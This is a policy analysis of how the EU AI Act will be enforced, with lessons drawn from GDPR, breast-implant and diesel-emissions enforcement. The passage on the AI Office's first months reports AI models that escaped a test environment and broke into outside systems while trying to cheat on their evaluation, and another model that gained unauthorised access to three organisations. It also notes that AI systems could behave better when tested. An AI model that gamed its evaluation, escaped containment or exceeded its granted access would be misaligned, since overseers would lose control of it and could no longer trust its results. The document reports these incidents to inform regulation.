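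A company gains little by choosing where to appoint its representative, because the representative's state gets no exclusive power to supervise it. If an American company appoints a representative in Luxembourg, for example, then under the amended rules on the AI Office, Luxembourg's authority receives a copy of the Office's requests for information, learns of inspections beforehand and is told about serious incidents, but it has no veto.

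### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

A provider can also avoid the main duties without moving to another state. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm because its role is limited. This exemption can cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories; improve work a person has already finished; flag departures from someone's usual pattern of decisions, such as a teacher suddenly marking more harshly; or do preparatory work, such as translating files before an official reads them. A listed system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using their personal data, is always high-risk.

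The provider must document and register this decision, but no authority has to approve it. Any national authority can ask for the written assessment and reclassify the system, and a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules can be fined.

The Digital Omnibus made it harder to spot providers' decisions that their systems are not high-risk. It removed from the registration form the short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is on sale. Providers must still name the condition they rely on. Legislators wanted to cut paperwork, and the change does so, but only slightly. An official who wants to check the systems sold in Lithuania can no longer identify them from the entries.

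Most companies will gain more from classifying their own tools as low-risk than from any choice between states. A provider whose tool is close to the high-risk threshold saves the whole cost of the high-risk rules this way, and it runs a real danger only if an authority somewhere examines the file. Weak enforcement helps here only if it is weak in every country where the tool is on sale.

### Who supervises the most advanced AI

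Because the Commission alone enforces the duties of model providers (Article 88), the location of a model company's offices makes no difference.

The AI Office alone supervises systems built on a model by the company that made the model or by another company in the same corporate group (Article 75). It is also the only supervisor of AI in the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Google, Meta and TikTok, which won their case against Austria by relying on Irish supervision, all run such platforms, so the Office supervises the AI in them instead of Ireland or Austria.

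Some systems that a company builds on its own model stay with the national authorities:

- AI in regulated products, such as medical devices;
- AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity networks;
- systems for the administration of justice;
- systems "provided by" police forces, border authorities and, where financial regulators already supervise them, banks and insurers.

The legislators explained in a recital to the amendment that national authorities should stay responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. The justice exception does not cover systems meant to influence elections, which are listed beside the justice systems in Annex III, so the AI Office supervises such a system when a company builds it on its own model.

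The AI Office's exclusive power covers providers, but it covers users of these systems only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. The Greek authority still supervises the conduct of a Greek hospital that uses a chatbot to answer patients' questions.

The Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority over these systems, and some more. It can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is necessary. Fines can reach the Act's general maximum, and the Office can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies. It may also accept binding commitments from a company instead of finding a breach. It must notify a country's authority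 before restricting a system there, but does not need that authority's consent.

Central enforcement by the AI Office removes the main incentive for leniency, which is that the country hosting a big company benefits from its jobs and taxes. The fines go into the EU budget, so the host country doesn't profit from them either. The drawback is that enforcement depends on one office. If 27 authorities could act, a company would have to avoid the attention of all of them. If the AI Office hesitates, for lack of staff or for political reasons, a national authority can only send it a reasoned request.

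### A chatbot, a hiring tool and a police assistant

Suppose a Seattle company sells a general-purpose model in the EU, has its representative in Dublin, and offers its own chatbot. A Belgian firm builds a hiring tool on the same model, and the Dutch police buy a version that the Seattle company has adapted to help detectives judge how reliable witness statements are. The table shows who is in charge once the high-risk rules apply.

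| Product | Provider | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises an organisation that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Seattle company | Commission, through the AI Office | Not applicable |
| Chatbot | Seattle company | AI Office | Authority of the country of use |
| Hiring tool | Belgian firm | Authority of any state where it is available | Authority of the country of use |
| Police assistant | Seattle company | AI Office or Dutch authority (unclear) | Dutch authority |

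If the chatbot does not tell Austrians that they are talking to a machine, the Austrian authority can ask the AI Office to act. Ireland's only special role is to receive copies of some documents. But if an Austrian advertising agency uses the chatbot to make a deepfake and publishes it without a label, the agency has broken its own duty as a deployer, and the Austrian authority can pursue it directly.

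The hiring tool ranks applicants, which involves profiling them, so the Belgian firm cannot use Article 6(3) to escape the high-risk rules. The firm does its own assessment of the tool and needs no notified body. When a Slovak supermarket chain uses the tool, the Slovak authority can act against both the chain and the Belgian firm. If the Seattle company later buys the firm, the model and the tool will belong to one group, and the AI Office may take over supervision. This is not perfectly clear, because Article 75 refers to systems "developed" by companies in the same group, and the Belgian firm developed this one before the takeover. A corporate deal can therefore move supervision to or from Brussels, but not to a particular state.

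The police assistant is the hardest case, because the exception refers to systems "provided by" law enforcement authorities. In the Act's terms, the Seattle company is the provider and the police are the deployer, so on a literal reading the AI Office would supervise the product. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, instead describes the exception as covering systems that such authorities use. On that reading, the Dutch authority would supervise it.

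AKOS's version makes more sense of the rule. Article 75 covers a system only if the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model, and police forces do not train general-purpose models. An exception limited to systems that the police themselves provide would therefore almost never apply. But the legislators defined the exceptions for infrastructure and justice by what a system is for, and they could have done the same for the police instead of using different wording. Until the Commission or the Court settles the question, the Seattle company cannot be sure who may ask for its documents.

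The police could avoid the question by building the assistant themselves on the Seattle company's model and putting it into service under their own name, which would make them the provider. Because they did not make the model, Article 75 would not apply and the Dutch authority would supervise them. The AI Office would still supervise the model.

### The AI Office's first months

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a few days after a serious incident. In July 2026, two models from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit that was about to use the new powers had 36 people. Yicai reports that Brando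 Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

Thirty-six people is a small team for a job that includes examining the world's most capable models, and the 2026 amendment gave the Office more work. The amendment also requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the yearly budget negotiations. The Office can recover its supervision costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but only after it has proved a breach.

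The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

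In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the Office had first received documents the two companies volunteered and found them insufficient. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had to answer questions about an incident in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. As of early December, no enforcement steps beyond such requests were known.

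The Act may not cover these incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. One likely point of dispute is the exclusion for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since the OpenAI models escaped during a test. The Commission could answer that a company selling a model with systemic risk must keep that model secure wherever it runs. This is a good argument for models already on sale but a weaker one for unreleased models.

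Model providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but the Act also does not make it entirely clear how serious an incident must be before this duty applies. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI was in contact with the Office but had filed no formal report on a separate security incident, known as "RubyGems". A national authority that took a stricter view of the duty could not enforce that view.

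## What happened when other uniform EU rules were enforced state by state?

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so nobody yet knows how evenly member states will enforce them. Three older sets of EU rules, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules on medical devices and car approval, set common standards but left most of the enforcement to national bodies. Each led to a large, well-documented failure, after which the EU changed the rules.

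### Data protection: one lead authority per company

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. When a company handles personal data in several member states, the authority in the state of its main establishment leads the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads on most of the big American technology companies because their EU head offices are in Ireland (Business Recorder, *WhatsApp wins court backing to challenge $268 million Irish privacy fine*, 2026).

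The lead authority must send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If one raises a "relevant and reasoned" objection that the lead authority rejects, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities. The Board initially needs a two-thirds majority to decide, and its decision binds the lead authority.

GDPR enforcement is weak at the start of a case, because other authorities can object to a draft decision but the original regulation set no deadline for writing one. TechCentral.ie reports that member states have repeatedly criticised Ireland's Data Protection Commission for its slow pace, and that critics have accused it of siding with large technology companies against consumers.

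In urgent cases, a national data protection authority may act alone, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. Norway applies the GDPR without being an EU member, and its authority did this in July 2023, when it banned Meta from tracking Norwegians for targeted advertising without their consent. That October, the European Data Protection Board ordered Ireland's Data Protection Commission to impose the ban throughout Europe.

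### How WhatsApp's fine grew

The DPC began investigating WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook (now Meta), in December 2018. It had received complaints from individuals and a request for help from Germany's federal data protection authority. The DPC examined whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data, including what it shared with Facebook. After two years the DPC proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, and eight other authorities objected.

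Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*, a law firm's summary, describes what the Board changed in July 2021. The Board found an additional breach, of the GDPR's general principle of transparency. It told the DPC to take the turnover of the whole Facebook group into account when setting the fine, whereas the DPC had used turnover only to check that the fine stayed below the legal maximum. It also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. The Board left the exact amount of the fine to the DPC, but the DPC's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* records "a clear instruction" to increase it. The final fine was €225 million, four and a half times the top of the original range.

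Being based in Ireland would therefore have saved WhatsApp at least €175 million if the other authorities had had no say. They did have a say, but WhatsApp had still not paid the fine by 2026.

WhatsApp challenged the fine in an Irish court and the Board's decision in the EU's General Court. The General Court rejected the second action in December 2022 because it regarded the Board's decision as only an intermediate step. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 10 February 2026, according to the press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The Board's decision had bound the DPC on the breaches and on the need for a higher fine, so it directly concerned WhatsApp, which could therefore contest it. The Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the rules.

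The judgment gives companies a fair hearing against the body that decided their case, but it also lets them litigate in a second court for several years. According to a digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a national judge whose case depends on the Board's decision should normally wait for the EU courts to finish.

Delay matters because Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and an appeal blocks collection. The DPC's *Fines* table, last updated in April 2026, shows more than €4 billion in fines since 2018, of which the DPC had collected about €20 million, or half a percent. One Meta fine from 2022 accounts for €17 million of the amount collected. The table lists almost every other fine on a large platform as pending appeal.

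The French regulator, the CNIL, could act against Google without waiting for Ireland because the GDPR's lead-authority system does not cover the EU's separate rules on cookies. It fined Google €100 million in December 2020, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in January 2022. By contrast, the WhatsApp inquiry began two years before that fine and still has no final outcome.

### New deadlines for the lead authority

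The EU has strengthened the other authorities in two ways, the first through a court ruling. In December 2022 the Board told the DPC to investigate further how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used personal data. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order this. The General Court dismissed the case in January 2025, according to another digest by the Court of Justice of the European Union. If a gap in the lead authority's draft decision makes it impossible to know whether a company broke the rules, the Board may tell the authority to fill it.

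The second is a new law, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which will apply from 2 April 2027 according to the Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2025). The final text, European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), involves the other authorities much earlier. Within three months of confirming that it is in charge, the lead authority must normally send them a summary of the key issues. If they cannot agree on the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the Board decides urgently. The lead authority has 15 months in total to produce its draft decision and may extend this once by up to 12 months if the case is complex.

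A decision issued after the deadline is still valid. But if the lead authority misses even the extended deadline, another authority that had warned of a need to act may take provisional measures on its own territory, and the law presumes that the case is urgent. Courts must also consider missed deadlines when a complainant sues an authority for inaction.

These limits are not very tight. The WhatsApp draft took 24 months, and a case of that length would still meet the extended 27-month deadline. The new law also does not speed up the appeals that have delayed almost all of the Irish fines.

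### Medical devices: the silicone implants

Under a 1993 directive, the maker of a risky medical device needed a certificate from a notified body before selling it. The maker could choose a notified body in any member state and paid it for the assessment. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany.

Around 2000, PIP began filling some of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical grade it had declared, to save money. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, describe how it hid this. PIP kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its business records and forged invoices for the medical kind. It also mixed the two at random, so a patient could learn what was in her body only by having the implants removed.

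TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and renewed its approval each time. It announced every visit and never examined an implant or the company's business records. The law allowed surprise inspections, but the European Commission's staff paper *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) notes that notified bodies had never used this power. The same paper estimates that up to 400,000 women worldwide received the implants, including about 40,000 in the United Kingdom and 30,000 in France.

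France's medicines agency eventually noticed that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing, and recalled them on 29 March 2010. The Commission alerted all member states on 26 April, and they withdrew the implants over the following weeks and months. The other countries acted fairly quickly once one national authority had found the problem, so the failure was in the ten years before it was found. The extent of the medical harm is less clear than that of the fraud, because an EU scientific committee found no convincing evidence in 2014 that intact PIP implants needed to be removed.

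### What the certifier owed the patients

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body, which certifies medical devices, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records (*Judgment in Case C-219/15*, press release, 2017). It had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether they could claim damages from a negligent certifier.

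This standard is somewhat circular, because a certifier that does only the minimum is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to do more. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that a certifier would ever discover a fraud like PIP's through announced visits alone.

Leaving liability to national law also produced different results for the same certificates. The German court ruled against Schmitt in June 2017 because there was no evidence that TÜV had known or should have known of the fraud. In France, a court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded each claimant about €3,000 in interim damages. An appeal court reversed that judgment in 2015, but the Toulon court found against TÜV again in 2017 in a case brought by more than 20,000 women. A Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent in 2021.

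### Fewer certifiers and more control

In 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed to re-examine the notified bodies. Teams from several countries and the Commission carried out 25 joint assessments in 23 countries in 2013 and 2014, according to a later Commission overview. The EU then made such assessments compulsory. According to the 2014 staff paper, the thoroughness of the notified bodies' checks differed significantly, as did the way states appointed and monitored these bodies. The notified bodies acknowledged the differences.

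In 2014 a Dutch journalist, Jet Schouten, tested the standards of notified bodies with papers for a surgical mesh that was really the net from a bag of mandarins. Staff at three of the bodies indicated that it would probably pass.

Two regulations replaced the old directives in 2017. Certifiers of higher-risk devices must now make a surprise visit to the manufacturer at least once every five years, and a state can no longer appoint a certifier without a joint assessment by the Commission and experts from other states. The European Commission's (2025) evaluation of the regulations lists uneven oversight of certifiers among the reasons for the change.

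The stricter approach sharply reduced the number of certifiers, from roughly 80 under the directives in 2012 to about 20 qualified under the main device regulation when it began to apply in May 2021. By early 2026 there were 53 for medical devices and diagnostic tests together, according to Gesundheit Österreich (2026), an Austrian public health institute that surveys them. Some of the weaker bodies presumably left because they could not meet the new standard, as the reform intended.

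But the shortage also caused long queues for certificates, as the Commission admitted in a December 2025 proposal. The EU extended the transition periods several times, partly to prevent shortages of devices, so many products stayed on sale under the old certificates that the reform was supposed to replace. The proposal would ease the rules again and amend the AI Act's list of product laws, which determines how the Act applies to AI in medical devices.

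### Cars: the diesel tests

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, it needs a type approval, which certifies that the model meets EU rules on matters such as safety and pollution. Under a 2007 directive, the company could apply to the authority of any member state, and an approval from one was valid in all. Carmakers usually paid both the authority and the testing laboratory. EU law also banned defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving, except in a few cases, such as when they protected the engine from damage.

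Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide, about 8.5 million of them in the EU, with software that recognised the official laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during it. The group's European approvals came from Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom, and none of those authorities caught the software. Researchers at West Virginia University did much of the work that exposed it. In 2014 they measured a Volkswagen Jetta on American roads and found that it emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015.

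The European Commission's research centre had reported since 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but neither the Commission nor the states used these findings to look for defeat devices. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the states had failed to enforce the ban on these devices.

The penalties differed widely. In the United States, where the cheating affected about 590,000 cars, Volkswagen pleaded guilty and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus much larger sums in settlements. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018 over 10.7 million cars. In December 2016 the Commission had opened infringement proceedings against the four states that approved the group's cars, for not applying their penalties, and against the Czech Republic, Greece and Lithuania, for lacking proper penalties in national law.

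Germany's approval authority, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), ordered a recall in 2015 and approved a software update to remove the original defeat device. But with the new software, the exhaust cleaning worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and much of the German year is colder than that. In *GSMB Invest* (C-128/20, 2022), the Court of Justice held that a device that limits exhaust cleaning in this way is illegal if it has to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions, even if it protects the engine. That November, in *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (C-873/19), it held that environmental groups must be able to challenge such approvals in court. The group that had brought the case won it in February 2023, when a court in Schleswig found that the KBA had acted unlawfully in approving the update, which itself contained a defeat device.

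### Germany against Fiat

The KBA was much more suspicious of Italian cars. In 2016 it reported that the exhaust cleaning in several Fiat Chrysler models, including the Fiat 500X, switched off after about 22 minutes, when the official test lasted about 20. Italy, which had approved the models, answered that the system was protecting the engine.

Only Italy could withdraw the approval. Germany could refuse to register the cars for up to six months, but only if they posed a serious risk to road safety or seriously harmed the environment. It asked the Commission to mediate, but that did not resolve the dispute. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Italy in May 2017 and moved to the second formal stage in December 2021.

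Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016, a penalty that later led to the Court's ruling on double punishment. Germany and Italy were each harder on the other country's carmaker than on their own.

### The Commission's power to test and fine

Since September 2020, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 has allowed the Commission itself to buy or borrow cars already on sale, test them, order a recall throughout the EU, and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle that breaks the rules. The Commission also reviews how the national approval authorities work.

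States also can no longer rely on paperwork alone. Each must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, with a minimum of five. Germany registers roughly 2.8 million new cars a year, so it must test about 70. If a state finds a fault in a car that another state approved, it can restrict the car on its own market, and the Commission settles any dispute.

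Carmakers still choose which authority approves their cars. The reform left that choice in place and relies on others to check the cars after they are sold. The Commission does not appear to have used its new power to fine manufacturers yet, so it is hard to say how well this works. The lack of fines could mean that carmakers are behaving better, helped by emission tests on real roads since 2017, or that the Commission is reluctant to impose them.

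### Did the companies seek out lenient states?

The three records support parts of the explanation that companies move to the state with the weakest regulator and that states compete to be that regulator, but most of the evidence points to other causes of these failures.

Low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce explain why the large American companies went to Ireland much better than its data protection regulator does. Google opened its Dublin office in 2003 and Facebook followed a few years later, long before the GDPR created lead authorities. Amazon had similar tax reasons for choosing Luxembourg. A company that has settled somewhere for tax reasons still benefits if the regulator is slow, but the state did not need to offer slow enforcement to attract it.

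Supposedly lenient regulators have also imposed some of the largest fines. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, a decision Amazon contested. WhatsApp's penalty was then the second-largest under the GDPR, according to The Journal's *'Patent ambiguity': WhatsApp's record €225 million fine underlines grave transparency issues* (2021). The record is now Ireland's €1.2 billion fine on Meta in 2023. That fine is weak evidence of Irish strictness, because the DPC had proposed no fine and the Board ordered one. The DPC's €530 million fine on TikTok in 2025 is better evidence, because the DPC proposed it itself and no other authority objected.

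The DPC may have become stricter partly because it expects other regulators to overrule it. Its workload is also growing. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. In February 2026 the DPC opened an inquiry into the social network X and its AI system Grok, as The Irish Times reported in *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

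PIP does not fit the theory that manufacturers seek out lenient certifiers either. It chose a large certifier from a country with a reputation for careful engineering, and TÜV did roughly what the Court later said the law required. The certifiers that would have approved a mandarin net are closer to what the theory predicts, but nobody has shown that many manufacturers moved to them because they were lenient.

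In the car industry, the leniency mostly benefited domestic companies. Italy had little to gain from attracting Fiat but much to lose from recalling its cars, and the same was true of Germany and Volkswagen. A government protecting a domestic employer can do as much damage as one trying to attract a foreign company, and a rule against companies relocating would not prevent that protection.

OpenAI's case offers some support for the theory. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced the company to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about a month. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, so any national authority could act. In February 2024, its Irish subsidiary took over the service for European users. OpenAI may well have chosen Dublin for the same reasons as other American companies, but the change meant that Italy's regulator, which had acted fastest, had to pass any continuing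 breaches to Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

### The three records beside the AI Act

The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026. It separates the AI Act's high-risk systems from general-purpose models because different bodies supervise them.

| | Who picks the supervisor? | Can others overrule it? | Can the EU act itself? | How visible is harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The company, through the location of its main establishment | Yes, through the Board | It can bind national authorities but not fine companies | Low, since few people see how companies use their data |
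| Medical devices | The manufacturer picks its certifier; each state polices its own market | Yes, other states can restrict a device and the Commission settles disputes | It helps to vet certifiers but cannot fine manufacturers | High once a device fails, which can take years |
| Cars | The manufacturer picks the approval authority | Partly, since other states can restrict a car and the Commission settles disputes | Yes, it can test, recall and fine | Low for pollution, higher for safety faults |
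| AI Act, high-risk systems | Nobody in most cases; some providers pick a certifier | Yes, much as with medical devices | Only for systems under the AI Office | Low in hiring, credit and policing; higher in physical products |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Nobody; the Commission supervises all providers | No | Yes, it can demand changes and fine | Mixed, since break-ins may come to light but dangerous abilities often show only in tests |

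### What this predicts for high-risk systems

The Irish bottleneck is unlikely to recur for high-risk systems, because authorities won't have to wait for a lead authority's draft. PIP and the diesel scandal are better guides to what could go wrong, because in both cases the authorities relied on evidence that the company controlled. Most providers of high-risk AI will likewise assess their own systems and write their own documentation. Bias in a program that ranks job applicants is also harder to notice than a ruptured implant, since each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Volkswagen's software kept emissions within limits only during the test, and an AI system could also perform better when tested, whether or not its developers intended this. Authorities will probably miss such faults if they mainly read documents, but should find more if they buy systems and test them with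 their own data, just as researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions by testing a Jetta themselves.

Outsiders such as journalists, academics, trade unions or regulators in other countries are therefore likely to find many of the first serious breaches. Once one authority has proved a breach, the Act's safeguard procedure should spread the restriction through the EU fairly quickly, as happened with the implants. But the procedure doesn't start until an authority finds a breach, and each of the 27 may assume that another is looking.

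The Fiat dispute also suggests that states will be harder on foreign providers than on their own. One way to check this after 2027 will be to count how many of each authority's notified restrictions concern companies from its own country. If Germany's notifications were almost all about foreign software while other countries kept finding faults in German products, AI enforcement would be repeating the pattern seen with cars.

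Enforcement could be weakest in the public sector. If a national police force builds its own crime-analysis program and uses it only at home, the program is not on any other state's market. Foreign authorities then have no reason to inspect it, which leaves only an authority of the same state to do so. By contrast, Germany could test Fiats because they were sold there.

Certification of biometric systems could run into the same problems as certification of medical devices. If the EU strictly vets the notified bodies that issue certificates, there may be too few of them when the duties begin, and companies will ask for more time. The Digital Omnibus has already postponed the high-risk duties once, partly because the bodies were late. If the EU vets them loosely, certificates will be easy to get and worth less. Experience with devices suggests that the EU should approve the bodies well before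 the deadline, so that it doesn't have to choose between speed and rigour at the last minute.

### What this predicts for general-purpose models

Model providers cannot choose their regulator. The AI Office can also test their models itself, whereas the authorities that approved Volkswagen's cars relied on laboratory tests that the carmaker usually paid for.

But the Office shares a weakness with the DPC, because a whole industry depends on one regulator. When the DPC proposes a small fine, other authorities can object and the Board can raise it, but no national authority can force the AI Office to raise a fine on a model provider. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, but the Office decides how to respond. So the more likely failure is a slow or cautious central regulator that nobody can overrule, and the Office's small staff makes this more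 plausible.

Fines should be easier for the Commission to collect than they are in Ireland. An action in the EU courts does not automatically suspend a Commission fine, so a company that contests one must normally pay it provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. Litigation could still take years, and a model may be obsolete before the judgment. The Office's power to require changes to the most capable models, or to restrict them, while a case continues will therefore matter more than the size of the eventual fine.

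## How quickly can a state that breaks the Act be stopped?

The AI Act's fines are mainly for companies. If a member state itself breaks the Act, for example by letting its police scan stadium crowds for shoplifters, the Commission can sue it, which usually takes years. A national court can act within weeks, but only if someone brings a case.

### From complaint to judgment

Anyone can complain to the Commission about a national law. The Commission aims to decide within a year whether to pursue a complaint. In *Star Fruit* (247/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that a complainant cannot force the Commission to sue a state.

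If the Commission proceeds, it follows Article 258 TFEU. It sends a letter of formal notice, which normally gives the government two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion with a further deadline, and after that it can take the state to the Court.

The Court's first judgment normally only declares that the state has broken EU law. If the state does not comply, the Commission must send one written warning and then bring a second case under Article 260 to have it fined, as EU Reporter's *Commission to adopt monthly infringements package* explains. In December 2020 the Court ruled against Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary did not comply, and in June 2024 the Court ordered it to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day of non-compliance.

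Article 260(3) lets the Court fine a state in the first judgment, but only for failing to notify the national laws that implement a directive. The European Commission's *July infringements package* (2026) used this shortcut against Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands over a cybersecurity directive. It is not available for the AI Act, which is a regulation. EU legislators chose the more uniform form of law, which left the Commission with less leverage over a government that ignores the Act.

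Some governments comply long before a judgment. In March 2026 Slovakia began charging drivers of foreign-registered cars more for diesel. The Commission sent its letter on 29 April, and Slovakia ended the practice on 6 May. Belgium has been much slower. The Commission opened a case in 2019 over Belgian public bodies that paid their suppliers late. The Court ruled against Belgium in June 2025, but a year later the Walloon Region was still paying late.

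### Five years in Hungary

In June 2021 Hungary passed a law, presented as child protection, that restricted under-18s' access to content portraying or promoting homosexuality or gender change. The resulting case, *Commission v Hungary* (C-769/22), went through the whole first round of the infringement procedure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2021 | Parliament passes the law |
| 15 July 2021 | The Commission sends a letter of formal notice |
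| 2 December 2021 | The Commission sends a reasoned opinion |
| 15 July 2022 | The Commission decides to sue; it files the case in December |
| 5 June 2025 | The Advocate General advises the Court to find against Hungary on every ground |
| Spring 2026 | The Court rules against Hungary |
| 13 October 2026 | Parliament votes to remove the provisions |

The Commission took about a year and a half to file the case, and the Court needed more than three years to decide it. The law stayed in force the whole time. Bookshops had to sell some books in closed wrapping, and in 2023 the authorities fined the chain Líra 12 million forints for displaying the teenage graphic novel *Heartstopper* unwrapped, although a court later annulled the fine. The director of the National Museum lost his job that year after the museum let minors into a press photography exhibition that included pictures of elderly gay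 men.

The Pride ban of March 2025, which came with wider facial recognition powers, was also based on this law. Police later sought charges against the mayor of Budapest for organising the city's Pride march.

ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice*, a statement by a network of LGBTI organisations, reports that the Court eventually found Hungary's law in breach of the freedom to provide services, several directives, the GDPR and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. For the first time, the Court also found a separate breach of Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values. Sixteen member states had supported the Commission. The Court rejected Hungary's argument based on national identity, so that argument now looks less promising for a government that wants to use AI against a minority.

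Hungary's parliament voted to cut the anti-LGBTQ+ legislation about six months after the ruling (Euronews, *Hungarian lawmakers vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law*, 2026). By then, people who were 13 when the law passed were 18, so it had applied to them for the rest of their childhood.

### Interim orders and daily penalties

Under Article 279 TFEU, the Court can order a state to suspend a law or stop an activity while a case is pending. The Commission must show that its case is plausible and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and the Court then weighs the interests on both sides. The Commission can request this only once it has filed the main case. Before filing, it must send a letter of formal notice and a reasoned opinion, though it can shorten the deadlines.

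Once the Commission sues, the Court can quickly order a provisional halt. In July 2017 the Commission sued Poland over logging in the Białowieża Forest, and the Court provisionally ordered a halt a week later. Poland kept felling some trees, citing public safety. In November the Court threatened a penalty of at least €100,000 a day, after which Poland largely complied. The Court gave its final judgment in April 2018.

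A government may still refuse to comply. In July 2021 the Court ordered Poland to suspend parts of its disciplinary system for judges that threatened their independence. Poland did not do enough, and from October 2021 it owed €1 million a day. The Court halved the rate in April 2023, before its final judgment that June. The Commission deducted the total, more than €500 million, from Poland's EU funds. Poland could not avoid paying, but it put up with the penalty for a year and a half.

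A law allowing live facial recognition at demonstrations would be a good candidate for an interim order, since someone who stays away from a march for fear of the cameras cannot attend it later. The Commission's reluctance to seek one is more likely to be the obstacle than the legal test. Its case against Hungary's child-protection law was already before the Court when Hungary banned Pride, but it did not ask for an interim order.

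### What a national court can do

National judges can act against a conflicting national law without waiting for the Commission. In *Costa v ENEL* (6/64, 1964), the Court of Justice held that EU law takes priority over national law, including later statutes. In *Simmenthal* (106/77, 1978), it added that every national judge must set aside a conflicting statute without waiting for parliament to repeal it or a constitutional court to annul it. Administrative bodies have the same duty, so a police chief must follow the AI Act even if national law permits a scan that Article 5 bans.

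Judges must also be able to suspend a national law while they consider whether it breaches EU law. The Court established this in *Factortame* (C-213/89, 1990), a case about a United Kingdom law that kept Spanish-owned boats off the country's fishing register.

Suppose Croatia lets police match the faces of football crowds against photographs of suspected shoplifters. A season-ticket holder could ask a Croatian court to stop the scans, and the judge could grant an injunction within weeks. If the judge is unsure what the AI Act means, they can refer the question to the Court of Justice. They can keep the scans suspended while they wait for an answer, which typically takes about a year and a half, or a few months under the accelerated procedures.

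This works only if the fan knows about the scans, has a right to sue under Croatian procedure and finds a judge willing to act. In October 2025 Hungary's highest court upheld the ban on the Pécs Pride march, four months after the Advocate General had advised that the underlying law was illegal.

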